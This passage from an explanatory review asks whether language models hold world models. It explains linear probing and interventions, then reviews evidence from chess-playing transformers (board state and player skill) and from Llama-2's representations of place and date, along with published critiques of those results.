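# Do language models contain world models? The probing evidence from chess, space and time

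## What can a probe show, and what would count as a world model?

A language model is a neural network whose only task, in the main phase of its training, is to predict what comes next in a large body of writing. Current models can nonetheless answer questions about geography, write working software and prove theorems, and researchers disagree about what inside the network makes this possible. Some think the network stores an enormous number of correlations between words and little else. Others think training on text also produces a *world model*, an internal representation of what some part of the world is like and how it works, because such a representation helps with prediction.

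Two studies addressed this question by looking inside the networks. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) decoded the coordinates of places and the dates of people and events from Llama-2, a family of general-purpose language models from Meta. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) decoded chess positions and the players' strength from small models trained only on the text of chess games. Both studies used linear probes, and much of the argument about their results is over what a probe can show.

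### From text to activations

Before a language model can process a text, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are mostly words and word fragments in Llama-2 and single characters in Karvonen's chess models. At each position, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the model's weights (its millions or billions of internal numbers) to make that token more probable. A chess model is never given a board or a list of rules, but after the characters "1.e4 e", for example, a well-trained one should put nearly all its probability on 5 and 6, because e5 and e6 are the only legal replies that begin with e.

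Between input and output lies a stack of layers. Llama-2 and the chess models are both transformers, the standard design for language models, in which each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers. The list is 512 numbers long in the chess models and between 4,096 and 8,192 in Llama-2. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write one layer's work in two steps, which come to this:

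x_mid = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_new = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. The running vector x is the *residual stream*, and a final step turns its last value into predictions. Both studies examined the *activations*, which are the numbers in the stream at a given layer for a given token. Because layers add to the stream, information from an early layer can remain available to later ones. A *feature* is a property of the input that can be read from the activations. It often corresponds to a direction in this vector space, and the further the vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

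### Training and scoring a probe

A linear probe is a second, much simpler model trained on a network's activations. The researcher runs many inputs through the finished network, saves the activations at one layer, pairs each set with the true value of some property, and fits a weighted sum of the activations to predict that value. The network's own weights don't change.

For a numerical property such as latitude, Gurnee and Tegmark stack the activations for all their place names into a matrix A and the true coordinates into a matrix Y. They then choose the weights W that minimise

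‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in its training examples. For a property with categories, the probe computes one weighted sum per category and predicts the category with the largest sum. Karvonen's chess probes assign each of the 64 squares to one of 13 categories: empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour.

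Even a linear probe can memorise a good deal when it has thousands of weights, so what counts is its score on held-out items, examples that played no part in fitting it. For categories the usual score is accuracy, the share of correct answers. For numbers it is R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of the probe's squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

Suppose four held-out historical figures died in 1600, 1700, 1800 and 1900. Their mean death year is 1750, and the squared deviations from it total 50,000. If a probe misses each date by 50 years, its squared errors total 10,000 and its R² is 1 − 10,000/50,000 = 0.8. If it misses each by 150 years, the squared errors total 90,000 and R² falls to −0.8, which is worse than answering 1750 every time. Because R² depends on how spread out the targets are, the same typical error in years gives a high score on deaths spanning three millennia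 and a very low one on headlines from a single decade.

Researchers keep the probe simple because a more powerful one might work out the answer itself. If the activations only preserved the list of moves in a game, a large enough probe could calculate the board from that list, and its success would reflect the probe's abilities rather than the model's. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, describes a check that John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised for word-level properties. They scrambled the labels so that a probe could score well only by memorising, then subtracted that score from the score on the real labels. The difference tended to be large for linear probes and smaller for nonlinear ones.

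### Baselines

Whether a probe's accuracy is good depends on what the same probe would score on something that cannot contain the representation in question. In an early example, *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small language model on move lists from the board game Othello and probed it for the contents of each square: black, white or empty. The best linear probe was right about 80 percent of the time. Always answering "empty" would have been right 53 percent of the time, and linear probes on an untrained network with random weights reached 71 to 73 percent. A random network still scrambles its input in a consistent way, so a probe can pick up traces of the moves. The trained model's 80 percent is therefore a small gain over the random network.

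Baselines also vary with how researchers construct them. Nanda and colleagues, working with the same Othello model, report 34 to 37 percent accuracy for linear probes on a randomised network. Always answering "empty" would score higher, so they presumably fitted or scored this baseline differently. The margin over a randomised network is therefore easier to trust within one paper than across two.

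For a model trained on ordinary language, the text itself is a harder baseline to beat. Static word embeddings assign each word one fixed vector, regardless of context, learned from the words that tend to occur near it. These vectors contain rough information about geography because texts mention neighbouring places together. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, therefore count a world model as *learned* only if no equally simple function could compute it directly from the network's input. They add that establishing this for Gurnee and Tegmark's result would take more work. Comparison with a randomised network is not enough, because it controls for what the architecture preserves but not for how much of the map word statistics would have supplied anyway.

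### Interventions

If a probe beats every sensible baseline, the property it predicts is *decodable* from the network's activations, but the network may not use it. Researchers train the probe after the network, on a different task, and nothing in the procedure connects the probe's predictions to the network's output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe a hypothetical network in which one half of the activations contains a perfect representation of the world, but all the later layers read only from the other half. A probe on the first half would succeed completely, but its success would not explain anything the network does.

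Belinkov reviews work by Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues, who trained models on data in which a certain property never varied and so could not help with the task. Probes could sometimes still read the property out, which gives some reason to doubt that a model uses every property a probe can find in it.

The remedy is an *intervention*. The researcher changes the activations directly, leaves the input text alone, and checks whether the output changes as it should if the network uses the property. With a linear probe the edit can be a single addition:

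x′ = x + αp

Here p is the direction the probe found for, say, "this square is empty", and α sets how far to move the activation along it. If the model's predicted moves then fit a board with that square empty, the direction has some causal influence on the output.

Results have been mixed. In another study that Belinkov covers, Mario Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted a language model's activations using a probe that detects whether a subject is singular or plural, and the model got better at sentences that test subject-verb agreement. Yanai Elazar and colleagues instead deleted grammatical properties from the activations, and found that removing a property that probes detected very well did not necessarily make the model's word predictions much worse. Researchers therefore have to show separately for each property that the model uses it.

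A successful edit shows only that one direction matters in the cases tested, and other mechanisms may still account for much of the model's behavior. An edit that is too strong can also disturb other features or create activations that no real text would produce.

### The Othello precedent

The chess study grew out of work on Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip the discs they trap. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer model on 20 million games of random legal moves, and on new games its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. Linear probes for the board did poorly, but nonlinear probes got as few as 1.7 percent of squares wrong. When the researchers altered the activations until the probe's output showed a changed disc, the model's predictions followed the altered board, with an average of 0.12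 wrong or missing moves per position, against 2.68 without the edit. The model predicts moves for both sides, and its activations encode whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so the code for "black" flips every turn and a single linear probe for colour cannot track it. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues labelled squares mine, yours or empty instead, and linear probes reached 99.6 percent accuracy. Adding a vector to the activations then edited the board as well as the earlier, more elaborate method had. Li, Hopkins and colleagues had also trained a model on games between people, which did much worse than the one trained on random games: 5.17 percent of its top predictions were illegal, and the best nonlinear probe got 9.4 percent of squares wrong. Karvonen reports that the linear techniques gave poor results on human games too. That collection held only about 140,000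 games, however, so the cause might have been human play or just too little data. To find out which, Karvonen turned to chess, where millions of recorded human games are available.

### Three standards for a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say they have seen heated conversations about world models in which it was unclear what people were arguing about. One reason is that authors apply at least three different standards for what counts as a world model.

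**The property is decodable.** This is the weakest standard, and the one Gurnee and Tegmark mainly rely on. They claim that Llama-2 has "basic ingredients of a world model", but grant that representations of space and time are not in themselves a dynamic, causal model of the world. They also attempt something stronger by looking for individual neurons that respond to place and date, and altering a few of them. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give a more exact definition, under which a network contains a world model if a simple function of its internal state gives the same answer as a simple description of the world, such as a list of which disc stands where. The definition does not require any ability to simulate what would happen after an action. To exclude trivial cases, they require the representation to be learned, in the sense above, and also *emergent*, meaning that the output does not already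 contain it in an equally simple form. A representation of sentiment in a network trained to label reviews as positive or negative would not be emergent, because the output is itself the sentiment label.

**The model uses the property to produce its output.** Karvonen's chess study applies both this standard and decodability. It reads the board with probes, then edits the represented board and checks the model's moves. A model can rely on a property to a greater or lesser degree, as the Othello model does. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the correct set of legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests the model had some shortcut. Yet editing the board still changed its moves in those positions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg reserve the term "causally complete" for a representation that fully determines the output, and they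 doubt anyone will find one in a system like ChatGPT.

**The model follows the rules of its domain and supports inference on new questions.** This standard concerns behaviour. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) ask whether chess models are *sound*, meaning that they choose a legal move after every legal sequence of moves that leaves at least one legal continuation. A single counterexample is enough to fail a model, even one that plays legally 99.9 percent of the time on ordinary games. Balogh and Jelasity also test for use, by asking whether the board that a probe recovers has any causal role in the choice of move. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) addresses inference. It describes a world model as a set of possible states plus a rule that assigns each input to one of them, and tests how a trained model adapts to new tasks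 whose answers depend only on the state. For instance, two orders of moves that lead to the same chess position should get the same answer to any question about where the pieces stand. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who disputed Gurnee and Tegmark's conclusion, also wants a representation that a system can reason with, and does not think that correlations from which one can estimate a location amount to that.

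A model can meet the last of these standards, rule-following, without meeting the other two. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that a program could predict every board in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences. It would never break a rule, but they see little point in saying that it has a model of the game. A network may also represent the board accurately, use that representation for most of its moves, and still make an illegal move in some rare position. We therefore can't tell whether a network represents the board just from whether it always follows the rules.

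## Does a language model trained on chess games track the board and the players' skill?

Chess notation doesn't record the whole board. The opening "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" shows that a white knight moved to f3, but not which square it came from or where the unmoved pieces are. To continue a game legally, a model has to recover this information from the moves so far or find a shortcut that works nearly as well.

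Behavioural tests had already shown that chess models recover much of the board position. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a model on 200,000 games in a notation that gives each move's starting square and destination. They then gave it the first 51 to 100 moves of a new game, followed by the square of a piece that could move, and checked whether the destination it predicted was legal. It was legal 97.7 percent of the time when the piece was the one the player moved next, and 91.9 percent of the time for other pieces that could have moved. The test needs no probe, but it can't show how the network represents the position.

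### Two small chess models

Karvonen trained two transformers from scratch, one with 8 layers and 25 million weights and one with 16 layers and 50 million. The training text was 16 million human games from Lichess, a free chess website, about 120 times as many games as in the human Othello collection on which linear probes had done poorly. The models use a vocabulary of the 32 characters that occur in game records and can process up to 1,023 characters at once, enough for roughly 92 turns. Training the larger model took 38 hours on four consumer graphics cards.

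The smaller model made legal moves 99.6 percent of the time, and the larger one 99.8 percent. Both learned to play reasonably well. Against the lowest level of the chess engine Stockfish 16, which plays at about 1300 Elo (the standard rating of chess strength), the smaller model scored 46 percent and the larger one 64 percent, with a draw counting as half a win. They can't have done this by repeating games from the training data, because in a random sample of 100 of their games, each one differed from every training game by the tenth turn.

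### Reading the board

Each square has its own probe, with 512 weights for each of the 13 categories. Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games the models had never seen and tested them on another 10,000. Like Nanda and colleagues with Othello, Karvonen treated pieces as "mine" or "yours", in this case by training separate probes for White's moves and Black's. The probes for White read the activations at the full stop after each move number, where the model is about to predict White's move. Treating pieces this way improved accuracy considerably. In Karvonen's first write-up, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), a probe trained on all moves together, with pieces labelled white or black, was right on only 86 percent of squares.

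Separate probes classified 99.6 percent of squares correctly for the 16-layer model and 99.1 percent for the 8-layer model. The same probes got about 75 percent on randomised networks. Accuracy peaked at the sixth of 8 layers in the smaller model and around the twelfth of 16 in the larger one. Karvonen had thought it more natural for a network to compute the board as early as possible and use the remaining layers to choose a move. Instead, the deeper network takes about twice as many layers to compute the board, and its result is slightly more accurate.

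When Karvonen first published a figure of 99.2 percent, a commenter pointed out that this was consistent with getting only half of all positions completely right, and asked whether Karvonen had checked. The paper reports accuracy by square and by type of piece, but we can calculate a lower limit for whole boards from its square accuracy of 99.6 percent. An error rate of 0.4 percent on 64 squares averages 0.256 wrong squares per board. Every flawed board contains at least one wrong square, so at most 25.6 percent of boards can be flawed, and at least 74 percent must be entirely right. If errors on different squares were independent, about 77 percent of boards (0.996⁶⁴) would be entirely right. The true figure may well be higher, because errors probably come in groups. For example, a probe that puts a knight on the wrong square gets two squares wrong at once.

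For the 8-layer model, the same calculation gives an average of 0.576 wrong squares per board. That means at least 42 percent of boards are entirely right, and 56 percent if errors are independent. The two models have almost the same accuracy when scored by square, but may differ by 20 points or more when scored by board.

Empty squares can also inflate a probe's accuracy. At least half the board is empty at every point in a game, and the share grows as players capture pieces, so a probe can score well while mislabelling many of the remaining pieces. Balogh and Jelasity saw this effect in a model they trained on the same Lichess games. Their probe was right on 97.0 percent of all squares, but on only 91.8 percent of those that held a piece or that it labelled as holding one. Their probes read a different layer and used white and black labels, so these figures don't apply directly to Karvonen's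 models.

Karvonen's F1 scores for each type of piece are more reassuring. An F1 score falls both when a probe misses a piece and when it reports one that isn't there, and a perfect score is 1. For the 16-layer model, the scores range from 0.983 for the opponent's king to 0.998 for several of the player's own pieces. For the randomised network, they range from 0.47 to 0.67 for pieces and reach 0.82 for empty squares. The trained model's lead is much larger on pieces than on empty squares, as we would expect if it has learned to track the pieces.

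Probes can only find properties that someone has thought to label. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) instead applied sparse autoencoders to the 8-layer chess model. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each set of activations from a few features chosen from a large collection. Many of the features the autoencoders found tracked only surface facts, such as the presence of a certain character. Others responded to a knight on f3, or to a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board, which is a relation between pieces rather than the position of one piece. Because the autoencoders had no chess labels, these features are some evidence that the probes' categories match how the network organises its activations.

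### Deleting a piece

To find out whether the model uses the board that the probes recover, Karvonen edited it by the vector addition introduced earlier:

x′ = x + αp

Here p is the probe's direction for a particular piece on a particular square, and a negative α removes the piece.

Karvonen's second write-up, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* (2024), describes a position in which the model's most likely move was to push the white pawn from c2 to c3. Karvonen took the "white pawn" direction from the c2 probe and subtracted it from the residual stream at several layers, without changing the text of the game. Karvonen also removed the c2 pawn from a separate copy of the board, then sampled five moves from the edited model's probabilities and checked whether each was legal on that copy.

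The test is demanding because the deleted piece is always the one the model was about to move. If a random pawn in a corner were deleted instead, nearly all of the model's usual moves would stay legal. Over 5,000 positions, only 40.5 percent of the unedited 16-layer model's moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 92.0 percent after the edit. For the 8-layer model, the figure rose from 41.0 to 90.4 percent.

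The edit seems to open up squares for other pieces as well as discourage the model from moving that pawn. Karvonen also checked the edited model's moves against the original board. Only 85.4 percent of the 16-layer model's moves were legal there, compared with 92.0 percent on the altered board, so at least 6.6 percent were legal only with the piece gone. For example, with the c2 pawn off the board, a queen on d1 can move through c2 to b3. Without the edit, only 0.1 percent of the model's moves were illegal on the original board.

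The edit is still crude. In the c2 example, the probes showed that the pawn was gone, but they also showed the other white pawns much less distinctly than before. Adding the "empty" direction for the square lowered the success rate, though it should have helped if the model stores the board neatly. When α, the strength of the edit, was too small, the model kept producing moves for the missing piece, and when it was too large, the model produced random characters. When Karvonen searched for a suitable α separately in each position, about 98 percent of the moves were legal. This is an upper bound, because the search picked whichever value worked.

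The result also depended on which layer was edited. Editing only the fifth layer of the 8-layer model gave 85.5 percent legal moves, close to the result of editing several layers, but editing only the first gave 7.7 percent, far worse than no edit. The best layer to edit is next to the one where the probes decode the board most accurately, as one would expect if later layers use the board representation from there.

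Davis and Sukthankar (2025) obtained much the same result in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, using a 12-layer chess transformer they trained on a different notation. At each of the first 25 moves of 500 games, they edited the model's activations to delete the piece it was about to move, then measured how much of its total probability went to legal moves. With a well-chosen strength, the edit succeeded 92 percent of the time, except on the opening move, which needed a much stronger edit. But only a narrow range of strengths worked, and that range shifted and shrank as the game went on. They suspect that later activations contain finer detail, which a strong edit overwrites.

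### Estimating the players' strength

The moves in human games also depend on the players' skill. Players rated 1200 and 2200 will often choose different moves in the same position, so a model that can tell them apart should predict the next move better. Karvonen's models never receive the ratings, so they would have to infer skill from the moves.

The first probe for skill predicted White's rating as a number, from activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, but the same probe on a randomised network was off by only 215. Most players in the collection are rated between 1550 and 1900, so a guess near the middle is seldom far wrong. Anyone would also find it hard to tell a 1700 player from a 1900 player after a few dozen moves.

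Karvonen therefore used the probe for an easier task with a clearer answer, sorting players rated below 1550 from those above 2050. It was right 90.5 percent of the time on the 16-layer model and 88.6 percent on the 8-layer one, compared with 69.3 and 70.2 percent on randomised networks. These scores establish that the activations separate weak players from strong ones, but not that the model places players on a fine scale, because the test excluded everyone between 1550 and 2050. Karvonen also acknowledged in the first write-up that the model might be tracking something correlated with skill rather than skill itself. A preference for certain openings could be one example.

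The skill probe performed best at the final layer, whereas the board probes peaked earlier. Karvonen guesses that the network computes the board state and a range of candidate moves while separately estimating the players' strength, and that this estimate influences the final choice among the candidates. The edits described next are consistent with this guess, but they don't test the order of these steps.

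### Making the model play better or worse

For the skill edit, Karvonen averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games between strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak ones, using turns 25 to 35 in both cases. The difference is a vector that points from weak play towards strong play. Adding a small multiple of it to the residual stream should make the model play better, and subtracting it should make the model play worse. A vector from the skill probe also worked, though a little less well.

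The models then played 5,000 games in each condition against Stockfish's lowest level. Some games began from the normal starting position and others after 20 random moves. Karvonen kept the edits weak enough that more than 98 percent of moves stayed legal. The table gives the models' scores in percent, again counting a draw as half a win.

| Model and start | No edit | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
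|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

Without an edit, the random opening cuts the larger model's score from 69.6 to 16.7 percent. Karvonen suggests that the model keeps much of its ability but doesn't apply it, though the drop could also mean that it had only learned patterns that fail outside familiar games. On Karvonen's account, the model is trained to predict how a game continues, whoever is playing, and people who open with 20 senseless moves are probably bad at chess. A good predictor should therefore predict more bad moves, and a model that plays its own predictions will play badly.

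Two observations support the explanation. When Karvonen ran the skill probe on 4,000 games with random openings, it labelled 99.4 percent of them low-skill. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the probe was trained on ordinary games and had only two labels to choose from, and the random-opening games don't closely resemble either group. The edit is better evidence. It used a vector computed from ordinary human games and raised the score from 16.7 to 43.2 percent, which unfamiliar positions alone would not obviously explain.

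There was much less room for improvement in games that began from the normal starting position. The players in the training games have an average rating of 1,690, above the models' own level, so a model that predicts typical play in those games already plays about as well as it can.

The vector recovered only half of what the larger model lost to the random opening, 26.5 of 52.9 points. Karvonen can't tell whether the other half reflects a real weakness in strange positions, a crude edit, or both.

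Later work on a different kind of chess model makes the general idea more plausible. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2 in *Playing Dumb*. Maia-2 is a transformer that predicts the move a person of a given rating would make. They collected over a million positions in which it blunders when set to a low rating and finds the best move when set to a high one. Linear probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96 percent accurate, and the rating setting made almost no difference to their accuracy.

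Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, which turns activations into moves. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves on new positions of this kind rose from 14.4 to 82.8 percent. A single linear layer can't do much chess analysis, so most of what it needed to find these moves must already have been in the activations. A network can therefore play weakly without losing the information it would need to play well. Maia-2 receives both the board and the ratings as input, so the result isn't evidence about whether a model can work these out from text.

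### How far the chess evidence goes

The board meets the first of the three standards for a world model, decodability, very well, and skill meets it somewhat less well. Probes on the trained model beat probes on randomised networks by about 25 points for the board and about 20 for skill. The board result also fits the requirement that a representation be learned, because the position of the pieces can't be calculated as a weighted sum of the characters in a game record.

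The second standard requires the model to use the representation, which probes alone cannot show. In the chess study, editing the models' internal board and skill estimate changed their play in the predicted direction. The board edits succeeded 92 percent of the time. Some of the failures may come from other mechanisms that don't rely on the edited board, but the edits also damaged the representation of neighbouring pieces, so it is hard to tell how many failures the edits themselves caused.

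Karvonen hardly tested the third standard, reliable rule-following and inference on new questions. The model's moves were legal 99.8 percent of the time, which is one illegal move in 500, but this was in fairly ordinary games. Balogh and Jelasity, by contrast, searched for legal games that would lead such models into error. Karvonen also did not explain how the layers turn a string of moves into a board, which Mei investigated in *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*.

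The models are also tiny compared with general-purpose language models, and chess is an unusually favourable case. Its rules are fixed, the moves so far determine where every piece stands, and a model that loses track of the pieces will soon make illegal moves, which training directly penalises. A model has much less need for such an exact record when predicting ordinary writing, since it can usually complete a sentence about Marseille, for example, without representing the city's latitude.

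## Do Llama-2's activations contain a map and a timeline?

Gurnee and Tegmark found that a linear probe can read the coordinates of thousands of well-known places from Llama-2's activations. They compiled six lists. Three contain places, covering the world, the mainland United States and New York City respectively, and they mix cities with lakes, universities and bridges. The other three pair historical figures with their year of death (1000 BC to AD 2000); songs, films and books with their release date (1950 to 2020); and *New York Times* headlines with their publication date (2010 to 2020).

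The researchers ran each name through the model, usually with no other text, and saved the activations at its last token, where the model has first read the whole name. They then trained a ridge probe on each layer to predict the coordinates or the date. To keep the probe from dating a song by recognising the artist, they put all of an artist's works in either the training data or the test data. They also rewrote names like "Dallas County, Iowa" as "Iowa's Dallas County", so that the last token would not be a state. About a quarter of the names in the world dataset had endings like "Iowa". The rewritten names still include the state, so the model only needs to know roughly where Iowa is to place the county.

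The table shows R² on test names for the three sizes of Llama-2, using activations from 60 percent of the way through the layers. The last column is for a nonlinear probe, a small neural network with 256 hidden units.

| List | Names | 7B | 13B | 70B | 70B, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
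| New York places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films, books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Larger models did better on every list. The New York list had the lowest R², probably because few texts mention a particular school or housing block, but it also improved the most in proportion, with an R² 64 percent higher in the largest model than in the smallest. If the headlines are spread evenly over the period, an R² of 0.746 means a typical error of about a year and a half. The published version also covers Pythia, a family of smaller models.

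Probe accuracy rose steadily over the first half of the layers and then levelled off. This fits earlier research on how models recall facts, which found that the early and middle layers retrieve information about a subject at the last token of its name. Asking for the latitude and longitude in the prompt made almost no difference, so the model seems to retrieve a place's location whether or not it is asked to. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy considerably.

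The nonlinear probe did not raise R² by more than 0.02 in any of the three models, which Gurnee and Tegmark take as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly. Other models may not. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) found that nonlinear probes consistently beat linear ones on GPT-Neo and DeBERTa-v2, two language models with fewer than 2 billion weights.

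### Is the geometry in the model or in the probe?

Gurnee and Tegmark raise a serious worry about their own result. Suppose the model has no map and only a separate feature for each country, which is 1 for places in that country and 0 for all others. A linear probe could then predict latitude like this:

latitude = 47 × (in France) + 36 × (in Japan) + …

If the activations encoded only which country each place is in, the probe would put every French place at the same spot in the middle of France. R² on the world list could still be high, because latitude varies much more between countries than within them. But the probe would have learned that France is north of Japan from the coordinates researchers trained it on, rather than from the model.

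To test this, they trained the probe on places from all countries but one, used it to predict the locations of places in the remaining country, and repeated this for each country. If the model had only country features, training without French places would give the probe no meaningful weight for "in France", and its predictions for France should be useless.

This test used proximity error, which is the share of all predicted positions that were closer to a place's true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the 70B model, leaving out a country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164, leaving out a US state raised it from 0.121 to 0.188, and leaving out a New York borough raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not much better than chance. The predictions for an omitted country tended to lie in the right direction from the centre of the map, but in the wrong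 place.

Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that the model represents relative positions and that the probe memorises how to convert these into degrees. They call this weak evidence, because the model could have membership features for areas other than countries. For example, if it had a feature for "in western Europe", a probe trained on Spain and Germany would put France in roughly the right area. Coarse features like this could easily bring the error below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, so an error below 0.5 doesn't rule them out.

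The probes generalized much better for dates. When the researchers left out a whole century of historical figures, the error rose only from 0.115 to 0.119. Leaving out a decade of songs, films and books raised it from 0.105 to 0.122. This test is easier, though, because a missing century usually has known centuries on both sides, so the probe only has to interpolate between them.

A related worry is that the model stores the latitudes of cities and lakes in unrelated ways and the probe adds the two together. The researchers therefore left out one type of name at a time. The error rose from 0.113 to 0.147 for world places and didn't rise for historical figures of different occupations. The exception was artworks, where it rose much more, from 0.159 to 0.271.

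In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) used the same data to search for the functions of location that a linear probe could best predict from Llama-2-7B's activations, rather than choosing latitude and longitude in advance. Some of these functions were easier to predict than the coordinates. After a rotation that made each function as localised as possible, many corresponded to individual US states, and the equivalent functions of time corresponded to decades.

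So something like the membership features in the France example does seem to exist. The model could still contain a map, because the rotation favours localised features and might produce them even from a smooth map. The result also fits a conjecture by Gurnee and Tegmark, who suspect that the model uses a mesh of reference points at several scales and represents each place as a mixture of the nearest ones. Such a mesh would contain membership features and still have its own geometry.

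### Space and time neurons

None of these tests shows that the model uses the information the probe extracts. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore looked for single neurons whose input weights resemble the probe's directions. A neuron, one unit of an MLP layer, takes a weighted sum of the residual stream and adds back a fixed vector, scaled according to that sum. Its input weights therefore work like a small probe, but they were learned from next-token prediction alone. Several neurons with weights similar to the probe's each tracked the latitude of places or the date of works fairly well, across several types of name.

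The first version of the paper called these neurons "very strong evidence" that the model uses spatial and temporal features, although the evidence was then only correlational. The published version adds two interventions on Llama-2-7B. In the first, the researchers set one time neuron in layer 19 to a series of fixed values while the model predicted the decade of a famous song, a film and a book. The predicted decade changed in all three cases. For comparison, they did the same with nine other neurons from that layer.

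In the second, they set one neuron at a time to zero, ran the model on Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten passages where its next-token prediction worsened most. For one space neuron, most of these passages were about which continent or region something is in. After "Mount Etna, one of the tallest active volcanoes in", for example, the loss on "Europe" rose by 1.97, which means the word's probability fell to about a seventh of its former value. Setting one of the time neurons to zero mainly worsened predictions of song and album titles from the early 1990s.

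The other space neuron mattered most for descriptions of climate, where the link with location is less clear. The largest increase in loss came in a passage about a town with a "tropical savanna climate (Köppen", where the next token is "Aw". Aw is the Köppen code for a tropical savanna climate, so the model could predict it from the preceding words without using the town's location. The neuron may have as much to do with climate vocabulary as with latitude.

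These experiments show that a few neurons aligned with the probes affect relevant predictions. But the first covers only three works, and the results given for the second come from the most affected passages, so they are little guide to how much the neurons matter on average. Neither experiment tests whether changing the location that the probe decodes makes the model treat the place as being somewhere else. Gurnee and Tegmark regard causal tests as the natural next step, but say that their models had trouble with basic questions about spatial and temporal relations without multi-step reasoning, which makes such tests harder to run.

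### Marcus and Davis's objection

The paper's first version, from October 2023, concluded that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". Marcus, with help from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, responded to that claim the same month. The published version changed the wording to the "basic ingredients of a world model", which fits the evidence much better.

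Marcus had little doubt about the results, but objected that a correlation between activations and locations is "no substitute for a map" and that researchers had been extracting rough geography from word statistics since at least 2009. Ruder, in *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, agreed that the finding was not very surprising and wanted to see Llama-2 compared with older models. The Llama-2 paper does not make that comparison, so it leaves open how much of the map could come from word statistics alone.

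Williams (2025) argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that a match in structure counts as a representation only if the system uses it, and if this use helps explain why the system succeeds at some task. Without these conditions, almost any two things could count, because one can find a match in structure between them. Activations might also resemble geography only because they resemble patterns in language, which in turn resemble geography.

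Marcus and Davis also noticed that the published map puts a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic, where nobody with a mental map would put them. But the points on the map are the probe's predictions. A ridge probe minimises squared error, so if the activations leave it unclear whether a name belongs to England or New England, the best prediction is somewhere in between, in the Atlantic. Gurnee and Tegmark say that their lists include many places the model doesn't know, so this may explain some of the misplaced cities. The model itself may also have them in the wrong place, and we can't tell from the plot which explanation is right.

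Davis's next point was that the map treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees and so misses that it runs in a circle. Fiji, at about 178° east, and Samoa, at about 172° west, are 10 degrees apart, but on this scale they are 350 apart. That is a fair criticism of the probe, because the researchers chose the scale, but it tells us nothing about the model. A probe could instead predict three coordinates on a globe, which have no such break:

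(cos lat × cos lon, cos lat × sin lon, sin lat)

Later work suggests that the model's own geometry may be round. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) measured how well several shapes, including a flat plane, a cylinder and a sphere, fitted the activations for cities. The sphere fitted best in every model tested. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) also describes a spherical arrangement for stars and constellations.

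Davis's most important challenge was whether the model uses the map. If the model were asked for the distance between a city plotted in the Atlantic and one plotted correctly, Davis was very confident that its answer would not follow from the misplaced position, and took that as evidence that the model makes no use of the map. Nobody seems to have published this exact test. Even if the answer disagreed with the plotted map, the error might be in the probe, and the model could have calculated the distance from its own, more accurate coordinates. A more informative test would be to edit the city's location inside the model and check whether its answers about distance change accordingly.

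### What happens when researchers edit dates and places

There is now good evidence that such edits work for dates. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, asked Llama-2-13B for facts such as Karl Popper's birth year while moving its activations by increasing amounts along a "birth year" direction. The year it gave for Popper went from the correct 1902 to 1929, 1957 and 1968. Over 100 people, the rank correlation between the strength of the edit and the stated year was 0.84, where 1 would mean that a stronger edit always gave a later year. Modell similarly changed the release years that Llama-2-7B gave for songs, films and books by moving its activations along a curve for time.

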